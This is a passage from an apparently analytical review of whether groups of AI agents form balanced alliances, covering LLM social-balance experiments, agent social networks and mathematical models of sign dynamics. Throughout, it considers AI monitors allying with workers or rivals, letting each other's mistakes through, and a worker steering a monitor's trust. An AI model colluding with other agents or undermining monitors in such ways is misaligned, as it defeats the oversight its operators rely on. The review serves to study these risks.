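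Family bias could also make a network look balanced without any agent reacting to a third party. Suppose agents from two model families evaluate each other, and each is more lenient than average toward its own family and stricter toward the other. Recording leniency as a positive link and strictness as a negative one gives two camps, with only positive links within each and only negative links between them. Four families would give four camps and a weakly balanced network. Researchers could not attribute such camps to balance theory without first assigning models to roles at random, or using a null model that preserves the rates of positive links within and between families.

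## Do language models adjust their relations as the theory predicts?

In the peer-preservation and grading experiments, one model judged another, but no third party was in conflict with either. Testing the argument's third premise requires such a third party, because under that premise the monitor M changes how it treats the rival R based on how each of them relates to worker A. *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024) tested this directly with groups of language models that repeatedly updated whether their relations with each other were positive or negative. The models are now more than two years old, so the results are best read as a record of how earlier models behaved.

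### Three agents and ten rounds

The main experiment used groups of three agents, all copies of the same model. The models tested were Llama 3 70B and the smaller Llama 3 8B, both from Meta, and Mistral 7B, from Mistral. Each agent held a positive or negative sign toward each of the other two, giving six one-way signs and 64 possible starting patterns. Cisneros-Velarde ran each pattern ten times. Each run had ten rounds, and in every round all three agents revised all their signs at once.

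The agents only answered questions. For example, an agent might receive a prompt stating that it had a negative opinion of Individual 1 and a positive opinion of Individual 2, and that Individual 1 had a positive opinion of Individual 2. The agent then had to answer whether its new opinion of Individual 1 would be negative or positive. Other runs used "appraisal" or "relationship" instead of "opinion".

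Cisneros-Velarde compared two update rules from mathematical sociology. Suppose M is revising its sign toward R, and A is the third agent:

- Under *homophily*, M considers what it thinks of A and what R thinks of A. (Elsewhere, the word usually means a preference for similar others.)
- Under *influence*, as the paper defines it, M also considers what R thinks of M. The prompts in the appendix do something else. They tell M what R thinks of A and what A thinks of M.

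Both prompts also include M's current sign toward R, but neither includes how R regards M, so the experiment hardly tests whether models return trust or distrust.

Three words and two rules make six settings, with 640 runs per model in each. A run counted as balanced if every pair ended with matching signs and the triad was balanced or weakly balanced. These are the percentages of balanced runs:

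| Setting | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship, homophily | 76.56 | 5.63 | no answer |
| Relationship, influence | 87.50 | 25.62 | 9.38 |
| Appraisal, homophily | 100.00 | 44.22 | 23.44 |
| Appraisal, influence | 54.69 | 0.00 | 7.81 |
| Opinion, homophily | 18.75 | 98.44 | 10.94 |
| Opinion, influence | 26.88 | 56.25 | 7.81 |

In the first setting, Mistral refused to answer, for instance because it considered the new relationship uncertain.

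Llama 3 70B never ended with three mutual enemies, so all its balanced triads satisfied the stricter definition. Llama 3 8B reached both kinds of balance. For both Llama models, the great majority of balanced triads had only positive signs. Three mutual enemies were most common with Mistral.

Under homophily, changing the word "appraisal" to "opinion" lowered the larger Llama model's rate from 100% to about 19% and raised the smaller one's from 44% to 98%. It is hard to see why a near-synonym would have such large and opposite effects if the models felt something like Heider's tension.

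### What simpler agents would have scored

Cisneros-Velarde does not report what agents that ignore third parties would have scored, but applying a fixed rule to each of the 64 starting patterns gives the answer:

| How every agent answers | Balanced under homophily | Balanced under the influence prompts | Balanced triads reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old sign | 7.8% | 7.8% | all five patterns equally often |
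| Tosses a coin | 7.8% | 7.8% | all five patterns equally often |
| Always says "positive" | 100% | 100% | three friends |
| Follows Heider's four rules exactly | 100% | 25% | the four strongly balanced patterns equally often |
| Says "positive" only about a friend's friend | 100% | 78.1% | nearly always three enemies |

The 7.8% in the first two rows is 5 of the 64 starting patterns. Four are strongly balanced and the fifth has three mutual enemies, so all five count as balanced before any model answers a question.

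Mistral scored 7.81%, or 5 of the 64 starting patterns, in two settings: appraisals with influence and opinions with influence. Cisneros-Velarde found that Mistral's balanced triads there were spread evenly over the possible patterns and took this as evidence of diversity. The simplest explanation is that Mistral left every sign as it was. Its other rates correspond to 6, 7 and 15 patterns, and only appraisals with homophily, at 15, produced a sizable increase.

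The ten repeats also added little evidence. Of the 17 rates in the results, 13 are multiples of 1/64, which means the number of balanced runs out of 640 was a multiple of ten. If the repeats had been independent, only about one count in ten should have been a multiple of ten. This probably happened because Cisneros-Velarde set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their answers, to zero. A model then nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so each rate is based on about 64 separate cases instead of 640.

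Unless a sign became neutral, the 38,400 answers in each setting were responses to at most 48 different prompts. Each prompt contained three signs, which can be combined in eight ways, and there were six ways to number the individuals. Some prompts test the rule that the enemy of an enemy is a friend, because in them the agent and another individual both dislike a third. The published rates combine the answers to those prompts with all the others over ten rounds. A table of the answers to each of the 48 prompts would be better evidence for the third premise than the share of balanced triads.

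### Balance from agreeable agents

An agent that always answers "positive" scores 100% without considering who is in conflict with whom. Developers train chat models to be agreeable, and Cisneros-Velarde suggests that safety training may explain why the Llama models ended with more positive signs than Mistral, which, as far as the author knew, had no such training. But the models also differ in their training data, and the larger Llama model differs from Mistral in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training.

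Even an incomplete tilt toward positive answers can have a large effect. If each of the six final signs is positive 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 74% of triads are balanced. At 97.8%, the share of balanced triads is 87.5%, the same share Llama 3 70B scored for relationships with influence.

Following Heider's rules exactly could not have produced that score. Under homophily, the two members of a pair compare the same two opinions of the third agent, so they have the same opinion of each other after one round, and the triad is balanced after two. Under the influence prompts, the signs form two separate loops, one in each direction around the triad, and no answer passes information between them. Both loops become balanced, but they match in only a quarter of cases. Llama 3 70B scored far more than 25% in two of the three influence settings. Because its triads never ended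 with three mutual enemies, the most natural explanation is that the model favors positive answers.

The types of balanced triad that formed support the same conclusion. Agents that followed Heider's rules exactly would end with all three as friends in a quarter of their balanced runs, and with two friends against the third in the rest. According to Cisneros-Velarde, homophily instead led the Llama models mostly to three friends when the prompts used "appraisal" or "opinion", including in the setting where the larger model scored 100%.

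The exception was Llama 3 70B with opinions and homophily, where the balanced triads were spread evenly, as they would be under Heider's rules. This is the experiment's best evidence of balancing, but it is limited. Of the 64 starting patterns, four were strongly balanced from the start and only 12 led to balance.

### Signs that kept changing and signs that froze

Cisneros-Velarde also measured how often a triad that started in balance had the same signs after ten rounds, and how often any triad kept its signs through the last five rounds:

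| Model | Balanced start unchanged | No change in the last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46.67% | 92.19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.67% | 49.95% |
| Mistral | 84.00% | 99.78% |

Agents that followed Heider's rules would change only one of the five balanced starts, the one with three mutual enemies, so 80% of the balanced starts would stay unchanged. Llama 3 70B left far fewer unchanged. It altered at least 42% of the four strongly balanced starts, and Llama 3 8B altered at least 79%. These minimums assume that every balanced start the models left unchanged was strongly balanced. Pressure toward balance doesn't explain changes to these triads, but agreeableness could, because an agreeable model tends to befriend the agent that two others have shut out.

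Mistral's signs had almost always stopped changing by the last five rounds, yet only 12% of its runs ended in balance. The other 88% or so settled into a pattern that was neither balanced nor moving toward balance. Llama 3 8B was still changing signs in half its runs, so some of its rates might have differed if the experiment had stopped a round earlier.

### The reasons the models gave

The prompts asked for an explanation of each new sign, and some of the explanations resemble Heider's reasoning. In one, Llama 3 70B changed its sign toward an individual from positive to negative because that individual disliked somebody who liked the model, which it said created "a sense of dissonance". So the Llama models did not make every sign positive. The word "dissonance" appeared in 13.8% of Llama 3 70B's answers for appraisals with homophily, but Mistral never used it.

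These explanations are weak evidence about how the models reached their answers. The Llama models were prompted to state the sign before explaining it, so their explanations may be justifications in terms learned from psychology texts. Llama 3 8B once explained that it would think less of Individual 2 to agree with Individual 2's negative view of somebody else, which makes little sense.

Llama 3 70B used the phrase "social balance" in only three of its 230,400 answers, and all three broke Heider's rule. The model liked Individual 0, Individual 0 disliked Individual 1, and Individual 1 disliked the model. As the enemy of an enemy, Individual 0 should have remained a friend, but the model turned against Individual 0 and cited "social balance theory" as the reason. It reacted to a chain of hostility by distrusting everyone in it, as in the additive view of Guha and colleagues.

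### Groups of six and ten

Cisneros-Velarde also ran larger groups, starting each of ten runs per setting from random signs. The prompts now listed how the two agents stood toward every other member of the group. The table gives the number of runs, out of ten, that ended in balance:

| Setting | Llama 3 70B, six / ten agents | Llama 3 8B, six / ten agents | Mistral, six / ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
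| Relationship, homophily | 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 | – / – |
| Relationship, influence | 4 / 0 | 5 / 6 | – / – |
| Appraisal, homophily | 4 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 1 |
| Appraisal, influence | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 7 |
| Opinion, homophily | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 6 / – |
| Opinion, influence | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 4 / 10 |

A dash means that Mistral had no balanced runs or gave no answer.

Six agents have 30 one-way signs, and only 203 of the roughly 1.07 billion possible patterns are weakly balanced, or about one in 5.3 million. A model therefore can't score well here by leaving its signs unchanged, and nearly all the balanced runs, including Mistral's, must have become balanced through changes of sign.

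But the balance was mostly of the weak kind. Every balanced run was strongly balanced in only two settings, both with six Llama 3 70B agents. The models also tended toward more negative signs than in groups of three. Weak balance has its own trivial solution, in which everybody distrusts everybody and each agent is a camp of one. Agents that trust only the friends of their friends would often reach that state. The counts do not show whether the balanced groups had two camps, several, or as many camps as members, so they are poor evidence that the agents formed alliances.

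Which of these outcomes occurs matters more to a company than the share of balanced runs. Ten agents that all distrust each other might check each other's work carefully but get little done. If a few monitors and workers formed a camp, they might let each other's mistakes through.

### When agents have to work out who likes whom

In all these runs, the prompts gave the agents every relevant sign, which real agents would have to discover for themselves. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds beyond the current signs. They also could not gain by having an ally or lose by trusting the wrong agent. Every group consisted of copies of one model, and no agent had a role such as monitor or rival. The prompts called the other agents "individuals", so a model may have answered as it thought a person would.

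*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a review of 576 simulations with language models, repeated the three-agent experiment with Llama 3 70B and changed several of these conditions. The agents received names and personalities, and each had to infer from their conversations how the other two got along. Afterward, each agent described its opinion of the others in its own words, and a program converted the descriptions into signs by scoring their emotional tone. The reported share of balanced outcomes fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. The researchers concluded that models reproduce balance when the prompt gives them a template for it but do not tend toward it without one.

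The size of that fall is doubtful, because the baseline probably combines all six settings in Cisneros-Velarde's experiment. The more exact figure given for the original setup, 60.73%, is exactly the average of Llama 3 70B's six rates in that experiment. It can't be the result of the stated 640 runs, since 388 balanced runs would be 60.63% and 389 would be 60.78%. The new version asked about opinions and assumed homophily, and compared with the original rate for that setting, 18.75%, balance became more common.

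Comparing the steps of the new experiment is more useful. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports that adding interaction alone changed the rate very little. Giving the agents different personalities lowered it by 14 points, and with the signs hidden as well it was 26 points lower. Telling agents outright who likes whom therefore seems to matter. Still, a 34.4% rate can occur without any pressure toward balance, because agents whose signs are positive about 84% of the time would reach it by chance. Models tend to write politely, and a program that scores tone may count polite distrust as positive.

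In the agents' conversations, an agent that was friendly with two mutual enemies typically remarked on the awkwardness but kept both friendships. This leaves a triad with exactly one negative link, which is unbalanced under both versions of the theory. Agreeableness therefore produces balance if the two enemies also make up, but prevents it if they keep quarreling while everyone else stays friends with both. A monitor with the habit of keeping both friendships would go on trusting a worker that its fellow monitor had good reason to distrust.

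No test of this kind appears to have been published for models from 2025 or 2026. For this review, six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, were shown the original prompts and asked what the experimenter was studying. All six recognized the experiment. Repeating it on them with the same wording would therefore partly test whether they know Heider's theory. A useful repeat would have to hide its purpose and measure what the agents do, such as how often they check each other.

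### Platforms where agents meet

Social networks for AI agents avoid some of these problems, because the agents have memories and nobody tells them how everyone regards everyone else. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, studied Chirper.ai, a site like X where all the users are language model agents. They collected seven million English posts by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024 and recorded who followed whom.

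The agents tended to follow others whose posts resembled their own, and connected agents became more alike over time. They sorted themselves into political camps less strongly than people do. On a measure of how far links stay among the like-minded, where 1 is complete separation, the agents scored 0.13 and a human network 0.58. By another measure, however, the agents were much more polarized than people, scoring 0.78 against 0.33 to 0.42. Agents that had posted something toxic were only slightly more likely to be linked to each other than by chance, a weaker tendency than in two comparable human networks.

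None of this tests structural balance, because a follow is at most a positive link and the network has no negative ones. Hashemi and Macy mention balance theory when discussing triangles of agents that follow each other, but they measure only how common these triangles are. The second premise fits their data poorly, since only 42.8% of follows were mutual. However, that matches the figure for human networks, and a missing follow isn't hostility. The site lets agents dislike posts and unfollow each other, so a signed network could be built from its records.

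*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a larger dataset from the same site, covering about 70,000 agents. The agents ran on a mixture of models, which Cisneros-Velarde's groups lacked, but the dataset has the same limitation because it too relies on follows.

Moltbook, a forum where AI agents can post, comment, mention each other and upvote posts, had more than two million registered agents according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). *Let There Be Claws* links agents that took part in the same discussions or commented on each other's posts. A comment can praise or attack another agent, so these links have no positive or negative sign until someone classifies the text. No signed analysis of Moltbook appears to exist, and one would be hard to interpret because the public record doesn't show how much of an agent's behavior comes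 from a human's prompts.

One simulation, described in *Experimental evidence on the emergent social network patterns of LLM-driven multi-agent system* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), recorded both positive and negative relations between agents that had memories, profiles and teams. Each agent's relation to another had a strength between −100 and 100, and after an interaction a language model could raise or lower it by up to three points. Agents with shared contacts were more likely to form new relations than in a randomized network. But when the researchers measured team cohesion, they dropped the minus signs, so a team of bitter enemies would count as just as cohesive as a team of close friends. They saved the relations at the start and end of each simulation, so researchers could use the same data, with the signs restored, to test whether agents with a shared enemy became friendlier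 than agents without one.

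## Where repeated adjustment of signs ends

Published experiments have not settled whether language models revise their relations because of third parties. Even if they do, the argument's fourth premise also requires these revisions to end in balance. Since 2005, physicists and mathematicians have studied whether such revisions end in balance, using models in which agents change signs by a stated rule. Nobody designed these models for AI systems, so any conclusion drawn from them about monitors and rivals is an inference.

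### Repairing one triad at a time

Antal, Krapivsky and Redner (2005), in *Dynamics of Social Balance on Networks*, studied two rules for networks in which every pair of agents has a link. They called the simpler one *local triad dynamics*:

1. Pick a triad at random. If it is balanced, leave it alone.
2. If its members are three mutual enemies, make one of the three links friendly.
3. If it has exactly one negative link, make that link friendly with probability p. Otherwise, turn one of the two friendships hostile.
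4. Repeat until every triad is balanced.

This rule is based only on the chosen triad. But each link in a group of ten agents belongs to eight triads, so changing a link's sign to repair one triad also changes each of the other seven from balanced to unbalanced or the reverse. Antal and colleagues compare this to a married couple's separation, after which friends may have to redefine their relations with each of them.

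The rule works well in a group of four. In the example of the workers A and B, the monitor M and the rival R, suppose that M and R start as enemies and that M's checks count as negative. If each link in an unbalanced triad is equally likely to change, which means p = 1/3, every repair has a one-in-three chance of balancing the whole network. It therefore takes three repairs on average, but the resulting camps depend on luck:

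| Final camps | Probability |
|---|---|
| {A, B} and {M, R} | 45% |
| {A, B, M} and {R} | 17% |
| {A, B, R} and {M} | 17% |
| Any other balanced division | 21% |

In large networks, the outcome depends on p. Repairing three mutual enemies always creates a friendship. If p is at least one half, repairs of the other unbalanced triads create at least as many friendships as they destroy, so friendships accumulate until everyone is friends. If p is below one half, gains and losses cancel out before that point, and the share of friendly links settles at

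1 / (√(3(1 − 2p)) + 1)

| p | Friendly links | Balanced triads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 49% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 65% | 51% |
| 0.49 | 80% | 61% |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 100% |

Antal and colleagues show that the signs in this steady state are uncorrelated, so the last column is exactly what chance would produce with that share of friendly links. Although each revision balances a triad, the network would be no more balanced than one with the same signs shuffled. AI agents could therefore satisfy the third premise perfectly while the fourth failed.

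A finite network eventually becomes balanced, because a long enough run of lucky repairs is always possible. When p is below one half, the network ends in two camps, but the time this takes grows roughly like the exponential of N², where N is the number of agents. When p is above one half, the time grows only with the logarithm of N.

Local triad dynamics also allows any link in the triad to change, whereas an agent normally controls only its own attitudes. If two of its friends are enemies, it can't reconcile them and can only drop one of them. Górski and colleagues studied a version in which one member of the triad revises its own links, and the threshold rose from one half to three quarters. These agents need a much stronger preference for reconciliation before everyone becomes friends.

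### Taking every acquaintance into account

Under the second rule, *constrained triad dynamics*, two agents consider everyone they both know. The process picks a link at random and compares the number of unbalanced triads in the network before and after a change of its sign:

- If the number would fall, the link changes.
- If the number would stay the same, the link changes with probability one half.
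- If the number would rise, the link stays as it is.

Since a change of sign switches every triad that contains the link, a link changes whenever more than half of its triads are unbalanced.

In simulations, this rule usually led to balance quickly, even in large groups. The result depended on the share of friendly links at the start. Below about 40%, the network split into two camps of nearly equal size. The camps became more unequal as the starting share rose, and above about 65% all links became friendly.

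But under this rule, a network can also get stuck in a *jammed state*, where it is unbalanced but no single permitted sign change reduces the number of unbalanced triads. Three pairs of friends, each hostile to the other two pairs, form such a network. Every hostile link belongs to two balanced and two unbalanced triads, so changing its sign leaves the number of unbalanced triads the same. Since the rule sometimes allows such changes, the six agents can leave this state.

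Antal and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which every possible change must increase the number of unbalanced triads. They prove that states meeting this definition exist for nine agents and for eleven or more, but not for ten or for fewer than nine.

### Nine agents that cannot reach balance

The simplest jammed state of this strict kind has three groups of three friends, with only hostile links between the groups. Suppose the groups are three monitors, three workers and three rivals. A triad with one member from each group consists of three mutual enemies, so 27 of the 84 triads are unbalanced.

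A monitor and a rival share the three workers as enemies. If the two became friends, their triads with the workers would become balanced. But their triads with the other two monitors and the other two rivals would become unbalanced, because each of those four is a friend of one and an enemy of the other. The number of unbalanced triads would rise from 27 to 28, so the rule forbids the change.

In the example with only M and R, neither had allies to prevent the friendship. In groups like these, a friendship between a monitor and a rival reduces imbalance only if the workers outnumber the other monitors and other rivals combined. Under this rule, a company could make such a friendship less likely by using several monitors that trust each other.

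Whether this jammed state counts as a failure depends on the definition of balance, because the network is weakly balanced, with three camps.

These nine agents could leave this arrangement if just one sign change were allowed to increase the number of unbalanced triads. If one rival befriends the three monitors in turn, the number goes from 27 to 28, then to 27 and then to 24. The other two rivals can follow without increasing it again. With 15 agents in each group, however, the first friendship adds 13 unbalanced triads, and after seven friendships there are 49 more than at the start. The total falls below its starting value only when the rival has befriended all 15 monitors.

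Marvel, Strogatz and Kleinberg (2009) show in *The Energy Landscape of Social Balance* that at most half of the triads in a jammed state are unbalanced. No link in a jammed state can belong to more unbalanced triads than balanced ones, because changing its sign would then reduce the number of unbalanced triads. Since this is true of every link, unbalanced triads can't outnumber balanced ones in the whole network.

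### How often groups get stuck

Antal and colleagues show that a network of N nodes can have at least about 3^N jammed states, far more than its 2^(N−1) balanced ones. But in their simulations, large networks almost never ended in a jammed state unless every link was hostile at the start, and even then jamming became less common as the networks grew.

*Social Balance on Networks* (Chatterjee, Svoboda and colleagues, 2022) argues that jammed states still matter in large groups. They proved that a group of N agents can reach a jammed state with three camps if each agent starts with at most N/12 − 1 friends, or nine friends in a group of 120. They also proved that this jammed state re-forms after a disturbance that changes up to nine of each agent's links.

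These proofs show that such an ending is possible, not that it is common, so they don't contradict the simulations. But the condition of few initial friendships fits rivals better than cooperating workers, so a large group of AI systems with conflicting goals could start in the range where the proof applies.

Chatterjee and colleagues also designed a rule, called *best edge dynamics*, and proved that it always leads to balance. It picks an unbalanced triad and changes whichever of its links belongs to the most unbalanced triads, even if this leaves more triads unbalanced than before. An agent following the rule must know how each of its friends and enemies relates to everyone else, and must sometimes accept these temporary increases in imbalance.

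### Why the weakest link changes sign

Signs alone can't distinguish a mild doubt from a deep hostility. Kułakowski, Gawroński and Gronek (2005), in *The Heider balance*, replaced them with numbers that are positive for friendly relations and negative for hostile ones. All links change continuously and at the same time. If x_ij is the strength of the link between i and j, it changes at the rate

dx_ij/dt = Σ_k x_ik x_kj

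The sum runs over every third agent k. Each one pushes the link between i and j in the direction that would balance the triad, and pushes harder when its relations with i and j are stronger.

Suppose A trusts B with strength 0.5 and M with strength 0.4, but B and M distrust each other with strength −0.2. All three relations are mutual. The last two columns give the strengths after about 1.2 and 2.3 units of time:

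| Link | Start | Initial rate of change | Time 1.2 | Time 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.5 | 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.08 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| A–M | 0.4 | 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| B–M | −0.2 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The quarrel between B and M weakens A's friendships with both at first, but those friendships last long enough to end the quarrel. All three links then grow stronger.

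A short calculation shows why B–M is the link that changes sign. Call the three strengths x, y and z. The model says that dx/dt = yz, so the square of x changes at the rate

d(x²)/dt = 2x · dx/dt = 2xyz

By the same calculation, y² and z² also change at the rate 2xyz, so the differences between the three squares stay constant. In the example, the squares start at 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04, and each initially falls at a rate of 0.08.

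In any unbalanced triad, the product xyz is negative, so the squares of all three links fall and the smallest reaches zero first. The weakest link then changes sign, which makes xyz positive. The squares grow from then on, so no link changes sign again. However, if two links tie for weakest in absolute value, both approach zero and neither changes sign.

*Analysis of a Continuous-time Model of Structural Balance* (Marvel, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2010) reports that the differences between the squares of the three link values stay constant as the links change. It also notes that the two agents in the weakest rivalry have reason to cooperate against the third. If the links between three mutual enemies start at −0.5, −0.4 and −0.2, the link at −0.2 becomes friendly and the other two stay hostile.

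The continuous model helps with the earlier case of two monitors, M1 and M2, and a worker, A, who all distrust each other. Signs alone did not show which link would become friendly, but in this model the outcome depends on which pair distrusts each other least. If the monitors rarely find fault with each other but often with A, they become allies against A. If M1 finds little wrong with A's work while the monitors constantly dispute each other's reports, M1 and A become allies. A company worried about the second outcome would need to measure how strong the distrust is, because all three signs start out negative in both cases.

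### From three agents to large groups

Kułakowski and colleagues simulated groups of up to 500 agents. Every group became balanced, even when all its relations were hostile at the start. Larger groups became balanced faster because more third agents acted on each link.

Marvel and colleagues then proved a similar result for mutual links, using a version in which each agent also has a relation to itself, which they interpret as self-confidence. If X is the table of all strengths, the model becomes dX/dt = X², and its solution is

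X(t) = X(0)[I − tX(0)]⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The initial table can be split into separate patterns, each of which gives every agent a number and has its own weight λ. By time t, that weight has become λ/(1 − λt). The pattern with the largest positive initial weight is the first to grow without limit, at time 1/λ, and it dominates the others. Agents with positive numbers in this pattern form one camp, and those with negative numbers form the other.

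For random starting strengths, the probability that this happens approaches one as the group grows. If relations are friendly on average at the start, a large group ends with nearly everyone in one camp. If the average is zero, the group splits into two camps of about equal size, and simulations suggest the same for a negative average.

The model correctly assigned 33 of the 34 members of a karate club that later split in two, although Marvel and colleagues had to shift the starting strengths downward to get this result. It also assigned 15 of 17 countries to the correct side in the Second World War, all except Denmark and Portugal.

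In this model, strengths grow without limit, but an AI agent that never checks another can't check it any less. Limits on strength can bring jammed states back. Suppose that strengths must stay between −1 and 1, and that all links among nine agents in three mutually hostile groups of three have reached these limits. Each hostile link belongs to four triads that push it down and three that push it up, so it stays at −1. Kułakowski and colleagues also tested a limit and still found balance, but their limit was ten times the largest starting strength.

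### When links run one way

Both the proof and the weakest-link calculation assume that every relation is mutual. *Dynamical Models Explaining Social Balance and Evolution of Cooperation* (Traag, Van Dooren and De Leenheer, 2012) drops this assumption and compares two rules, which it explains using two people called Bob and John.

Under the first rule, Bob asks everybody else what they think of John. He moves toward the opinions of people he likes and away from those of people he dislikes. This is the same formula as before, Σ_k x_ik x_kj, but now x_ij is what i thinks of j and can differ from x_ji. Traag and colleagues prove that this rule generally doesn't lead to balance.

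The sign of Bob's final opinion of John is the product of two signs, one for Bob as a judge and one for John as somebody being judged. When links are mutual, each person's two signs match, and the group splits into the usual two camps. A person's two signs can differ when links run one way. The group then has two schools of judges that disagree about everyone, but members of the same school don't necessarily like each other.

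For example, M and A might belong to the same school, which approves of M and disapproves of A. M then distrusts A while A trusts M, so the process ends in the pattern that status theory predicts for a monitor and its worker. A also distrusts itself. Guha and colleagues had noticed this side effect when they multiplied signs around unbalanced loops.

Under the second rule, Bob talks to John about everybody else. If they have similar opinions, Bob comes to like John more, and if they disagree, less. The formula is Σ_k x_ik x_jk, with the last two subscripts in the opposite order from the first rule. This rule does lead to balance from almost all starting points.

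The second rule works because two parties comparing opinions get the same result, so their opinions of each other change by the same amount. Suppose A's trust in M is 0.6 and M's trust in A is −0.3. The gap remains 0.9, but both numbers are positive once they have risen by more than 0.3. Because the gap is constant while the strengths keep growing, the two signs eventually match.

The homophily prompts in Cisneros-Velarde's experiment with language models correspond to this second rule. In practice, the rule would require R to tell M whom R trusts. The rule leads to balance, but it is also easy to exploit, because a rival that wanted M's trust could repeat M's own opinions.

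One-way links also make jammed states possible in smaller groups. *Gain and loss of esteem, direct reciprocity and Heider balance* (2016) finds that five agents have at least five times as many jammed states as balanced ones (at least 80, compared with 16). In related simulations, groups reached balance once researchers gave agents a moderate tendency to return each other's attitudes. The fourth premise therefore depends partly on the second, that signs are mutual.

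### Signs held fixed by instructions

In the models so far, every sign can change. But a company may instruct a monitor to distrust its workers whatever happens, and a rival's assigned goal may keep it opposed to them. Suppose that M and R are both fixed at −0.5 toward A and toward B. The link between M and R then changes at the rate

(−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 0.5

Even if the link between M and R starts at −0.8, which is strong distrust, it becomes positive after 1.6 units of time. A third worker in the same position would raise the rate to 0.75. In this model, M comes to trust R faster when it has more such workers to distrust, even though R has done nothing to earn that trust.

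If M is instead fixed at +0.5 toward both workers, the rate becomes −0.5 and M and R become enemies. Either way, the fixed signs also push A and B toward friendship, so the process reaches balance. The fourth premise holds here, but mainly because the instructions fix four of the signs and those four determine the other two.

Instructions can also make balance impossible. If a company fixes mutual distrust among M1, M2 and A, nothing other agents do can balance that triad. Balance remains possible exactly when the fixed links form a balanced network by themselves. The labeling test then divides the agents connected by fixed links into camps, and every free link can take the sign this division requires. A company could run this test on its planned roles before starting the agents, although passing doesn't guarantee that the agents will reach balance.

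The arrangement of fixed signs can matter more than their number. In *Instability of social network dynamics with stubborn links*, Shevkhali, Darooneh and Jafari (2019) simulated 100 agents with some negative links that could not change. When they placed these links at random, the network was likely to reach balance if fewer than about 20% of all links were fixed. This balance can only be approximate, because at 20%, about 1,300 of the 161,700 triads would have three fixed negative links and could never become balanced.

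Concentrating the fixed links within groups has a much larger effect. Suppose the 100 agents form five groups of 20, with fixed hostility inside each group and friendship between groups. Only 19% of the links are fixed, but 50.5% of the triads are unbalanced. Changing any one of the friendly links would increase the number of unbalanced triads, so the network is jammed. It has more imbalance than a jammed state without fixed signs could have. A company could create this pattern by making the agents within each sales team compete for the same customers while cooperating with other teams.

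An agent could also deliberately change its own relations to influence everyone else's. *Active influence in dynamical models of structural balance in social networks* (Summers and Shames, 2013) proves that in the continuous model any single agent can bring about any balanced division it wants by resetting its own links once at the start. In the triad of M1, M2 and A, the worker could make M1 its ally by reducing the distrust between them until that link was the weakest.

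This result depends on strong assumptions. The agent has to know the strength of every link in the network, and the change it has to make may be very large. Because links are mutual, resetting its attitude toward M1 also resets M1's attitude toward it. A real worker can't decide what a monitor thinks of it, though it can try to influence this through its behavior.

### Noise, missing links and group size

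AI agents make errors when they follow a rule. In 2022, the physicists Krzysztof Malarz and Janusz Hołyst studied a model in which each link usually takes the sign that most of its triads favor, but sometimes takes the other one. These errors are more common when the triads are almost evenly divided.

A group that started as all friends stayed mostly friendly up to a certain level of noise. According to an approximate formula, about 10% of links are hostile at any moment just below this level, and about half just above it. A group that started with random signs formed two camps only at a much lower noise level. A team of AI agents might therefore maintain a balanced network that the same agents could not have formed from a random start.

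In this model, larger groups tolerate more noise because the pressure from all third agents adds up. Shojaei and colleagues found in simulations that noise tolerance instead falls as the group grows if agents respond to the average pressure. It is unclear which assumption fits language models better.

A little noise can free a small jammed group, such as the nine agents that need just one temporary increase in imbalance. But in a continuous model where relations also fade over time, Goto and colleagues found that random disturbances made jammed states more common. They suggest this may be because jammed states far outnumber balanced ones.

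Missing links are a more basic obstacle, because nothing in these models changes a link that belongs to no triad. The ring of planner, coder, tester and deployer, with its one hostile link, would therefore stay unbalanced forever. Deng and colleagues simulated agents that each tried to reduce the number of unbalanced triads they belonged to. Groups with a link between every pair always reached balance, but groups with missing links typically got stuck before reaching it. Groups of AI agents that each deal with only a few others resemble the groups with missing links.

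Group size can also determine whether camps form. In Goto and colleagues' model, relations fade at a rate β unless third parties sustain them. If the starting strengths average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, the group splits into two camps only when it has more than about (β/2σ)² members. With β = 4 and σ = 0.5, for example, relations in a group of ten fade, but a group of thirty splits in two. Agents that quickly lose their records of each other could therefore remain neutral in a small team but divide into hostile camps in a large one.

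## Signs learned from experience and reward

In the last section's models, M's opinion of the rival R changes only because of their relations with A and B, not because of R's conduct. But an AI agent that works beside another for weeks can see whether the other's reports turn out to be true, and training can reward it for dealing with some agents and avoiding others. M can then learn the sign of its link to R from how R behaves.

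Balance can then arise without any agent reacting to a third party, as it can with leniency toward one's own model family, because each sign follows from a property of the two agents it joins, such as their goals or honesty. The argument's third premise would be false, but camps could still form, and their shape would depend on that property.

### Goals and reliability produce different camps

The following contrast is a derivation from the definitions, not a published finding.

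Suppose that each agent has one goal, that different goals are always incompatible, and that a link between two agents is positive if they share a goal and negative otherwise. The agents then form one camp per goal, with positive links within camps and negative links between them. With three or more goals, the network is only weakly balanced. *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance* (Bae, Shimada and Baek, 2025) makes the same point about people who befriend only those who wear their color.

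The result fails if some goals are merely compatible. An agent that writes documentation can work with a team that wants the program in Rust and with another that wants it in Go, while the two teams obstruct each other. That triad has exactly one negative link, so it is unbalanced under both versions of the theory.

Now suppose that each agent is either honest or a liar, that all the agents have learned who is which, and that a link is positive only if both sides trust each other. Take two honest agents, H1 and H2, and two liars, L1 and L2. For comparison, the middle column assumes that the honest agents share one goal and the liars share another:

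| Link | Sign if links record goals | Sign if links record reliability |
|---|---|---|
| H1–H2 | positive | positive |
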